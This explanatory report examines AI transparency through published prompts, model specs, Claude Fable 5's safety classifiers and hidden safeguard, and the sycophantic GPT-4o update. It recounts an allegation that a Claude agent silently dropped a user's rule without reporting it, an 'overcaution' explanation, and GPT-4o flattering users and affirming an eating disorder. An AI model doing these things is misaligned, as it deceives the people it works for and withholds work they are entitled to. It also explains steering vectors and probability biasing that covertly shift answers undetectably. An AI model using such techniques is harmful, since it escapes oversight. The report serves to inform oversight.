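A log is therefore much more useful than a single copy, as long as it is complete. xAI's log lacked the sentence that xAI blamed for the July posts. Willison suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would prevent forgotten uploads, but it might not have caught the July fault, because other code had inserted the old instructions. To catch that, xAI would have had to publish the assembled text that Grok received, with users' data removed, and not just the file its staff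 normally edited.

Readers also need a way to check that the published prompt is the one in use. They can ask the chatbot to recite its prompt and compare the answer with the published text, but the chatbot may refuse, make mistakes or repeat a version it found online. An auditor with access to the company's servers could compare the published text with recorded requests.

Chan suggests that developers work towards *hardware-signed attestation*. Secure hardware would sign a hash of the instructions actually given to the model, as it would for weights, and readers could compare it with the hash of the published prompt. The company would have to hash the fixed wording separately from parts that vary, such as the date. Chan warns that the method might slow the service down. It would also miss instructions that arrive by another route, as WhatsApp's notes apparently did.

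Without such a check, a regulator can verify little more than the public can. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office their system prompts, but receiving a prompt in confidence doesn't prove that the developer uses it.

Later in 2025, Grok began to claim that Elon Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said users had manipulated the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. With a verified copy of the live prompt, outsiders could at least have checked whether xAI had told Grok to flatter him.

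### Behaviour specifications

Models don't always follow their prompts, particularly in long conversations or when instructions are complicated. Some developers therefore also publish a *behaviour specification*, or model spec, which describes how they intend a model to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a "constitution" for Claude. Chan knew of no other developer that had published one.

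Unlike a system prompt, a specification is mainly for people to read, and the model may not see it while answering. It can also cover behaviour that a developer produces through training. A system prompt contains practical details that a specification usually omits, such as which tools are available.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made these changes because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Relying on judgment may well be the better way to guide such a model, but it makes compliance harder for outsiders to assess. Chan notes that it is easier to test whether a model ever produces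 a forbidden kind of content than whether it balances two principles well.

Chan proposes that developers publish two sorts of evidence that models follow their specifications, one of which is evidence of behaviour. For each behaviour in the specification, the system card would report a test result or explain why there isn't one. The developer would also add results from actual use and describe serious failures. Current cards have gaps. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but Chan found no clear test of whether it pauses for approval when it should.

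The other sort is evidence of process, such as who is responsible for compliance and how the company prevents unauthorised changes to the prompt. xAI's risk framework of August 20, 2025, described no such measures, although the company had blamed a prompt for Grok's antisemitic posts the month before. Government buyers may be able to request some of this evidence under US procurement guidance.

Chan concedes that a model that complies with its specification 98% of the time may not be meaningfully better than one at 95%, since one company's tests may be harder. Developers might also write vaguer specifications to make compliance easier to demonstrate.

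Mandatory specifications have support on the political right as well as among AI governance researchers. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* asks Congress to require them from the largest developers, while leaving the companies free to choose their values. Its best example is an internal Meta document of about 200 pages, leaked by a whistleblower in August 2025, that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after journalists asked about them.

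Meta might never have put those passages in a public version, and Chan acknowledges that a published specification is unlikely to reveal objectionable behaviour. A legal duty to publish would help most if regulators could also demand the internal document and compare it with the published one.

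## What to reveal about safety classifiers: Claude Fable 5's visible filters

Publishing a classifier is riskier than publishing a system prompt, because the people it is meant to stop would study it most closely. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it told users which subjects the new classifiers covered and promised to notify them each time it switched to another model. It revealed much less about how often the classifiers were wrong.

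### What Anthropic announced

In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic described three classifiers, one for cybersecurity, one for biology and chemistry, and one for attempts to distill Claude into a rival model. In Anthropic's apps, all three sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A further safeguard, aimed at developers of rival frontier models, initially worked without notifying the user.

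The system card explained how the cybersecurity filter works. A *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the second model on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks its automated testers generated, with extra weight on long tasks that an AI carries out by itself.

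Anthropic kept the classifiers' firing thresholds, training examples and full error rates private. The main figure it gave for ordinary use was that the classifiers fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. It acknowledged that some of these would be mistakes but did not say how many.

### Blocked at "Hello"

Users soon complained that the classifiers flagged harmless prompts. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Even "Hello" set off the classifier for Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Claude Code switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session. Anthropic notes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that the checks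 cover everything the model reads, including files and stored memories, so Famulare's work on disease may have triggered the filter before he asked anything.

Famulare also called the switch "silent". Anthropic had promised notices, but for some interfaces the system card mentions only a "session event", which a user might never see.

Outside testers could count the fallbacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded them on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers towards Fable's score, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Someone testing GPT-5.3-Codex in February could easily have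 missed that there were fallback answers to separate from the model's own.

In July, many ordinary users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), an outside benchmarking company took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had warned on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that a new classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often, but users apparently didn't connect that general warning with the answers they were getting.

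### Why most flagged requests can be innocent

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way for real ones:

- Harmful requests flagged: 1,000 × 99% = 990
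- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.5% = 49,995
- Harmless share of all flagged requests: 49,995 ÷ 50,985 = about 98%

The classifier gives the right verdict on 99.5% of all requests, yet about 50 of every 51 requests it flags are harmless.

Most people who get the weaker model have therefore done nothing wrong, and they can't allow for the change unless the company tells them. They also need a way to appeal, because a flag is weak evidence against the sender. If each request came from a different customer, closing accounts after one flag would punish about 50 innocent customers for every guilty one.

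Outsiders can't estimate what share of flagged requests are harmless without knowing the classifier's error rates. In this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01% for half of the flagged requests to be harmful. Even if it fell by 85%, to 0.075%, about 88% of flagged requests would still be harmless.

Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions doesn't show what share of requests the classifiers flag or how the flags are distributed among users. A session can contain many requests, so a classifier that flagged 0.5% of requests at random would flag at least one request in about 4.9% of ten-request sessions. A classifier that flagged biologists constantly and almost nobody else could also produce the published figure.

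### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first made the cybersecurity filter stricter. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models, and Fable returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flagged more routine coding requests. Anthropic explained that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it is more likely to catch harmful ones. It had made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

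In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. It rewrote the rules for which requests to block, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The June classifier would probably have flagged the nurse's question about a painkiller dose, while the August one would probably let it through because Anthropic wanted to allow clinical questions. A question about poisoning with the same drug might still count as toxicology.

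Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. In its system card, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share weights, the difference between their scores gives some idea of how much performance users lose to the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. As paddo points out, the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

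Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Less than 5% | Sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards fired |
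| June 9 | 407 of 410 | Runs of a hacking test that the classifiers flagged, after 27 turns on average |
| June 30 | Over 99% | Cases in which the new classifier blocked the technique Amazon reported |
| August 7 | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks after the update |
| September 1 | 5.1 points | Fable 5.1's loss on Terminal-Bench |
| November 9 | 55% fewer | Requests that Fable 5.2 blocked in early tests |

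None of these figures is a false-positive rate. The reductions of 85% and 55% are hard to interpret without the starting rates, and a classifier can block fewer requests by missing more harmful ones. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally caught dangerous content, but didn't report what share it caught.

A published false-positive rate would also need a clear definition. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic does intend to block virology, so a fallback triggered by a vaccine researcher's harmless question might not count as a false positive, though the researcher would count it as one. Both definitions are reasonable, but they could produce very different rates.

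Anthropic has also extended the filters to its less powerful Opus models. Opus 5 falls back on some cybersecurity requests, though less often than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. It doesn't fall back on biology requests, but Opus 5.5 does because it is more capable in that field. Opus 5.5 also has a classifier for frontier AI development. A biologist who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may therefore find that the newer model sends more questions back to the old one. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic says it is refining these safeguards partly by considering "account trust signals". The same request might then trigger a fallback for one customer but not another, and the help page doesn't list the signals.

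### Notices in the apps and the API

In the apps, Anthropic now labels each fallback answer with the name of the model that wrote it. For Fable 5.2, this is Opus 4.8 after a cybersecurity flag and Opus 5 after a biology flag. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Since June, Anthropic has become stricter about attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which can help with distillation. It now blocks these requests without offering another model.

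Businesses that use the API get more information but have to handle it themselves. By default, the API doesn't switch models when a request is blocked. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a normal response, not an error, and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The response usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. A program that checks only for errors could treat an empty answer as a successful one. UK AISI records the category and explanation in its testing software, so evaluators can tell a blocked answer from a wrong one.

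Developers can also ask the API to retry a blocked request on another model. The response then names the model that answered, marks where one model took over, and lists every attempt. This record is close to the route receipt Schmalbach proposed, and it includes the model's name, which his format left optional.

A developer can still miss a switch. If the classifier interrupts a response partway through streaming, the start of the response lists Fable as the model, even though Opus writes the rest. After a fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. Those answers carry no handover marker because Fable never refused the requests, so the developer has to check the model name or the list of attempts instead.

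Even a careful developer's notice of a fallback may not reach the person reading the answer. If a nurse uses an app that her hospital built on the API, Anthropic sends the notice to the hospital's software, and she sees it only if the hospital chooses to display it.

### Which details to withhold, and from whom

The security argument against notices is that attackers can use visible blocks to learn whether an attempt worked. Anthropic accepted this drawback and uses other measures to discourage attacks. It keeps Fable traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It also charges API customers for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

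The charge applies to biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where Anthropic says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Those rates could still be high enough that most of the people charged did nothing wrong. A mistaken flag on a short question would cost the user a fraction of a cent, but at Fable 5's launch price, one on a request containing 500,000 tokens (word fragments) of research papers would cost $5. Anthropic should publish the rates if it uses them to justify a charge.

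The security argument justifies keeping the thresholds, training examples and exact rules from the public, since they show which requests the classifier will block. It doesn't justify hiding the category of a block, because attackers already know what they asked about. It also doesn't justify hiding the overall false-positive rate, because knowing that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 200 doesn't help anyone choose a harmful request that will get through.

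Miss rates need more care than that, because a detailed list of the attacks a classifier most often misses would show attackers its weakest points. Only auditors and regulators should see such a list. The public could still get a broad summary, such as how many hours outside testers spent looking for a general bypass and whether they found one. Anthropic did this at launch, reporting that over 1,000 hours in its bug bounty programme had produced no such bypass, although AISI had made progress towards one.

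Governments have already done some confidential testing. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June update, and Anthropic reports that the researchers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding concerns resistance to attackers, so the nurse can't learn from it how often the filter interferes with her work.

An auditor could estimate the share of flagged requests that are harmless from records Anthropic already keeps. In the invented example, specialists who reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged requests could estimate that share to within about 1.4 percentage points. Random sampling wouldn't work for finding harmful requests that the filters missed, because there would be only ten among more than 9.9 million unflagged requests, so the auditor would have to send test attacks instead. Reviewers would be reading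 customers' private requests, so their access would need strict limits. Anthropic says it already logs all human access to the data.

Outsiders can measure false positives without seeing anyone's data by sending their own harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this with multiple-choice academic questions, using Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that its results are a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. A published error rate should therefore come with a date and the version numbers of both the classifier and the model.

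### Reasons and appeals

Online platforms have faced a similar problem for years, because the software they use to remove posts makes mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a user's content to explain what it did, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or contract term the content broke, and how the user can challenge the decision. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. It must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools.

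The Act covers content that users store or post, so it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that switches models. Anthropic's API response comes fairly close to the Act's standard for explanations, since it includes a category and usually a reason. But it doesn't identify what set off the classifier. Telling Famulare whether the cause was his message, a file or a stored memory would have saved him a lot of guessing, and would probably reveal little about the classifier's boundary.

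Anthropic offers less on appeals. Users can report a mistaken block through a feedback button, and Anthropic uses the reports to improve the classifiers, but it doesn't promise a decision on individual cases. Professionals can apply for looser safeguards instead. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to seek access to Mythos through its expanded verification programmes. These programmes may help a laboratory, but not a student whose homework keeps triggering the biology filter.

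A full appeal for every flagged question would be excessive. A removed post stays down until someone restores it, but a Fable user usually gets an answer from Opus within seconds. A ruling next week also wouldn't help the nurse with tonight's dose. Appeals matter more for people the classifier flags repeatedly and for anyone whose account is at risk. A person should review their cases and be able to correct the record.

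The Act also waives the duty to give reasons for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, such as spam. AI companies could similarly withhold explanations from accounts that are clearly attacking the filter on a large scale. They would need stronger evidence than the flags themselves, or most of the people denied an explanation could be innocent.

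## Changing a model's behaviour without telling the user: Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

For about two days in June 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 less useful to people who wanted help building frontier language models. This kind of safeguard gives users almost nothing to notice, because the same model still handles their requests. When a company blocks a request or switches models instead, it usually leaves some sign, if only in a log.

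### Three ways to weaken an answer

Fable 5's original system card named three methods. A company can apply any of them to one request and not to the next, and none of them permanently changes the model's weights.

*Prompt modification* is the simplest method. The service alters the text that reaches the model, perhaps by adding an instruction to leave out practical details. Because the instruction is text, a user might trick the model into repeating it, as people do with system prompts.

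A *steering vector* changes the model's internal activity and adds no text. As a model reads, it represents each word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list layer by layer. Some directions in these lists correspond to traits a person would recognise, such as politeness or confidence. Researchers can find such a direction by recording activations on examples that show the trait and on examples that don't, and subtracting one average from the other. The service then adds a multiple of that difference while the model runs:

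*h′ = h + αv*

Here *h* is the activation the model computed, *v* is the steering vector, and *α* sets the vector's strength. In a toy example with h = (2, 1, −1), v = (0, −3, 1) and α = 0.5, the new activation is (2, −0.5, −0.5), and the remaining layers work from that. The model may then choose different words, though its prompt and weights are unchanged. Setting α to zero restores normal behaviour, and setting it too high tends to produce nonsense.

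*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT) trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In a popular version, the add-on is two thin tables of numbers, and the service adds their product to one of the model's large tables. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million weights. Two thin tables of 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000 hold 64,000 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. A company could train an add-on that makes the model give weak answers on one subject, and load it only when a classifier flags a request.

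Weakening a model in just one subject is evidently difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The company then tracked the signs of distress and found no increase in the version it launched. It does not say which technique caused the failures.

### Section 1.5 of the system card

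Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the original policy the day after launch and credited Jonathon Ready with spotting it. The policy covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest phase of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and machine-learning chip design. Unlike the three visible classifiers, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". According to Anthropic's text, as quoted by thezvi, Fable would not fall back to another model and Claude would "still respond helpfully".

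Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply that it would affect a few customers heavily. If 0.1% of organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for 0.1% of all traffic, and the safeguard would affect about 30% of theirs. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower that share, but the safeguard could still have affected much of one team's work.

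The policy appeared in section 1.5 of a 319-page system card. The launch post listed only the three classifiers that came with notices, so a customer who read only the post would have had no reason to suspect a fourth safeguard.

Criticism began within hours. On June 10 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, so flagged requests in its apps now went to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice. On June 11 it published a revised card, which lists the change in a changelog and no longer contains the original paragraph.

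The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. The change will probably increase false positives, because a visible filter is easier to probe and may have to block a wider range of requests.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic was worried that other developers would use Fable to build powerful systems faster, and that these systems would have the same dangers as Anthropic's own models but weaker safeguards. It says it is unsure how severe this risk is. But if the risk is serious, withholding help with a few specialised tasks could slow those developers down while affecting very few customers.

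Anthropic's terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract mainly restrains companies that intend to follow it. Anthropic was most concerned about companies that don't, and a technical safeguard works on them too.

These are reasons to restrict help, but hiding the restriction needs a separate justification. The best one available is that a determined user who sees a block can reword the request or open another account. A mediocre answer doesn't reveal the restriction. A rival laboratory might accept it, build on it and lose several weeks, which would serve the safeguard's aim of slowing development.

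But Anthropic had accepted the drawback of visible blocks for hacking and for weapons-related biology. If secrecy were essential to stopping capable adversaries, those blocks would have been the first to hide. Large laboratories can also notice weak answers more easily than most users, because they have their own code and experts to compare them with. Without an unweakened Fable for comparison, they might still have missed the change, but a student or a small company would have been much less likely to notice it.

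### What a hidden safeguard costs users

Users lose some time when a model refuses, but they may carry a quietly worsened answer into their finished work. Suppose Anthropic had applied the hidden method to its biology filter, and the filter had wrongly flagged the nurse's question about a painkiller. She would have read a fluent answer under the usual model name, with no reason to check the dose elsewhere. The quoted policy said only that Fable would be less effective, not that it would insert errors. But if the answer had left something out, she couldn't have known whether the cause was the safeguard or a gap in the model's knowledge.

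Users also couldn't have reported the safeguard's mistakes, because a researcher whom it wrongly flagged would have seen only a disappointing answer. Anthropic would have lost its best source of information about false positives, and nobody outside could have checked its estimate of 0.03%. The boundary was also hard to place, since academics and safety researchers write training pipelines too. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers worried they had paid for work that the model hadn't done as well as it could.

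The safeguard could also have distorted published test scores. Rerouting in Codex could have done the same in February, but a careful testing team could at least have found the substitution in the logs.

The safeguard also makes Anthropic's own safety results a less reliable guide to the deployed system. In the launch post, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. That inference is weaker when a safeguard alters the model as it runs. Anthropic's main automated audit, of about 2,900 investigations, tested Mythos 5 without Fable's extra safeguards. It scored, among other things, whether the model left out important facts or failed to admit lazy work. A smaller set of about 440 investigations tested Fable with its misuse classifiers on, but the reported results were mainly about cooperation with misuse.

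In its risk assessment, Anthropic considers whether Claude might, of its own accord, undermine research at other AI companies. It expects that those companies would be fairly likely to detect serious attempts, partly through "clumsy or inexplicable actions". But a company that knows Anthropic may weaken answers on purpose will have more trouble recognising when a model does so by itself.

The objection about self-interest concerns the restriction more than the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, which would widen its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic may sincerely fear faster AI development and also profit from slowing its competitors.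 Switching to visible fallbacks didn't answer this objection, because the same people still get less help.

### A warning to everyone and notice to no one

The system card was a policy disclosure that named the subjects, the techniques and the expected scale. But without an event notice, readers could not tell which of their answers, if any, had deliberately been made worse. A researcher in a neighbouring field therefore had to doubt every weak answer, including the great majority that Anthropic had not altered. A notice would have confined that doubt to the affected 0.03%.

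Policy disclosure alone would be more defensible if a company made the same change for everybody. Anthropic did roughly this with Fable 5.2 in November. According to the launch post, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), Anthropic limited certain AI research skills during training, including improving language-model designs and optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. This left those skills at about the level of Opus 5.5. Because the limit is in the weights, there is no separate event to report, and researchers can measure the loss with ordinary repeated tests. Customers know what they are buying, though Howard's complaint about a widening lead may still apply.

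The June 9 disclosure was badly placed, but it did let people find the policy within a day of launch by reading the card. They would probably have taken far longer to find it by testing the model, if they had found it at all. ChatGPT and Codex users discovered they were being rerouted because they noticed odd behaviour and log entries, which a steering vector does not necessarily produce.

Anthropic was criticised because it had published the practice, so another developer could conclude that saying nothing is safer. That would be a gamble, since an employee might reveal the secret and the damage would then be much worse. Even so, the incentive to stay silent is a reason not to leave this kind of disclosure up to each company.

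### Why outsiders can't identify the cause

Most research on steering aims to make models more truthful, less toxic or easier to control, and has nothing to do with rival developers. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) considers what a company could do with the same tools without telling anyone. He uses *inference-time framing bias* to mean systematically steering a model, as it runs, towards an institutional, ideological or commercial point of view. In the commercial version, which he calls *Probability Placement*, an assistant favours a sponsor's product in what looks like an impartial answer.

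His formula describes a slightly different technique from a steering vector. It leaves the model's internal activity alone and changes the probabilities of the possible next words just before the service picks one:

*new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(λs)*

The score *s* is higher for words the company prefers, and *λ* sets how strongly the score affects the model's choice. Suppose a model is recommending a database and gives products A and B a 50% chance each. If the company's score triples A's weight and leaves B's alone, the weights become 150 and 50, so A's chance rises to 75% and B's falls to 25%. B can still appear, so no single answer looks censored.

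Suppose another company trains a model that recommends A 75% of the time with no steering. Someone who asks both services the question a million times will get the same pattern from each. Camargo proves this in general. If the unsteered model gives a word probability *P* and the company wants probability *Q*, the company can choose the score so that the multiplier is *Q/P*, which gives *P × Q/P = Q*. This works whenever the model already gives the word a nonzero probability.

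He calls this difficulty the *Inference Attribution Problem*. An auditor who sees only the outputs may be able to show that a service favours A, but not whether the cause is training, a hidden prompt, a search result or a steering rule.

Users would have found it hard even to detect a difference when the Fable safeguard was active. One poor answer would not have been proof, and the test that Gao and colleagues developed needs a trusted reference copy of the model. The closest one was Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, and they would have had to send the kind of request that triggered the safeguard.

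Camargo suggests another way to detect commercial bias, which is to ask mirrored questions such as "Compare Brand A with Brand B" and the reverse. Researchers could adapt it by giving a model the same programming task a few hundred times as part of a project to train a language model, and a few hundred times as part of a project to forecast the weather. A consistent gap in quality would suggest that the subject affects the model's work. It would not show whether the company had steered the model or training had left it worse at that subject.

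Auditors with inside access can verify more than outsiders can. Camargo proposes extending hardware-signed attestation to the steering rules, the sampling settings and the serving code. An auditor could then confirm which rules were running, and outsiders could see when the rules changed without seeing their contents.

The paper is conceptual, and Camargo says he has not established that any major provider secretly steers its models for political or commercial ends. His proof covers changes to word probabilities, and he extends the conclusion to hidden prompts and steering vectors by analogy. The proof also assumes that the company can produce exactly the pattern it wants. A real safeguard may be less precise and leave clues, as Anthropic's early prototypes apparently did.

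### Recommender systems and demoted posts

Camargo compares steering with the recommender systems that rank posts and videos, which the EU's Digital Services Act regulates. A ranking can shape what people see even when every item remains available, and a steered assistant can likewise favour one argument without blocking the others. He suggests that a future law could require companies to disclose any runtime policy that materially affects which products, arguments or points of view their assistants favour. He does not claim that the Digital Services Act already covers steering.

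The Digital Services Act's rule on recommender systems is a useful comparison, but it supports only part of what users needed in June. It requires platforms to explain the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, which suits a ranking that applies to everybody. Fable's safeguard picked out particular people because of what they had asked. That is closer to a platform demoting one user's post, for which the Act generally requires the platform to give reasons even though the post is still online. By analogy, a general description would be enough for a steering rule that affects all users, while a rule triggered by an individual's request would require notifying that person.

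### The dating company's code

In November, users again accused Claude of sabotage. Pietro Schirano, who has worked for Anthropic as a contractor, wrote on November 24 that Claude models tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied the next day that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time". Arbus separately mentioned the limits in Fable 5.2's training.

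Jake Kozloski, the founder of the dating platform Keeper AI, made the most detailed accusation. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating people's IQ. He published extracts from the company's logs. If his description is accurate, a Claude agent seemed to agree to add a policy on race, then removed it without reporting the removal.

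Arbus denied on November 27 that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work. He thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. According to *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he added that models without the new training limits, including Opus 5, behaved the same way.

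If Keeper shared its complete logs and code history, an independent programmer could settle part of this dispute by establishing what Claude changed and whether it told anyone. Selected extracts wouldn't be enough, because they might leave out an earlier instruction that explains the change.

It is much harder to establish why Claude did it. The model may have followed values it learned in training, invented a rule and stuck to it, or made an ordinary mistake. Anthropic could also, in principle, have steered it. Some evidence favours Anthropic's account. A dating app has nothing to do with frontier model development, and a self-imposed rule in the logs looks more like an agent's own planning than the effect of a steering vector. But an added instruction could produce similar text, and Anthropic's statement is the only evidence outsiders have that other models do the same thing.

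Some of the other evidence is weaker still. Schirano said that Claude, when challenged, would admit to "a mistake". Breunig argues that a model's apology isn't evidence, since models tend to apologise under pressure whether or not they did something wrong. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that a developer called Astropulse compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000, but this comparison can't distinguish sabotage from ordinary differences in skill. Astropulse also asked Gemini to inspect other projects. Gemini reported "active decisions" to slow the tools down, but it had no more access to Claude's motives than Astropulse did.

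Keeper could run a fairer experiment by restoring the code to its earlier state and repeating the request many times with skin tone and many times with a neutral preference, such as hair length. If Claude dropped only the skin-tone rule, the subject probably caused it. To rule out steering, someone would have to inspect Anthropic's records of which interventions were active for Keeper's requests. Arbus's statement about serving time is specific enough for an auditor to check against those records.

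Anthropic's explanation is more likely on the present evidence, but the company has made it harder to believe. Breunig traces much of the distrust among AI developers to the June safeguard, and Arbus had to point out that people were sharing screenshots of the outdated system card. Overcaution also doesn't excuse the behaviour Kozloski described. Many people objected to a dating app that filters users by race and IQ, and Claude could reasonably have declined to build it, but it should have told Keeper's engineers that it was leaving the rule out.

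## Experiments on users: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. Unlike Anthropic with its hidden safeguard, OpenAI did not intend to make any answers worse. It had first tested the update on a small group of users, who liked it.

### How an A/B test leads to a launch

In an A/B test, a company randomly splits its users into groups and gives each group a different version of the product. A common way to assign users is to hash each account number together with the name of the test. An account's hash stays the same throughout the test, so each user stays in one group. Because the groups are random, any large difference in how they behave probably comes from the version they received.

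The company then compares the groups. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the main measures as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

Suppose 10,000 users in each group rate one answer, and 80% of the ratings are positive for the old version and 82% for the new one. The company needs to know whether luck could explain the gap. The *standard error* measures how much luck typically moves such a difference:

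*√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 10,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 10,000) = about 0.0055, or 0.55 percentage points*

The 2-point gap is about 3.6 standard errors. If the versions were equally popular, luck would produce a gap that large roughly once in 3,000 tests, so the company would probably launch the new version.

But the result shows only that people pressed thumbs-up more often. If the nurse suggests too high a dose and the model agrees, she may well press thumbs-up.

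### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

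The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard question sets, safety checks, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and the A/B test. None of these specifically measured sycophancy, and the safety checks mostly concerned malicious users. Some of the staff worried about the model's tone, and some said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and launched the update.

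OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had recognized a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a regular user could have talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

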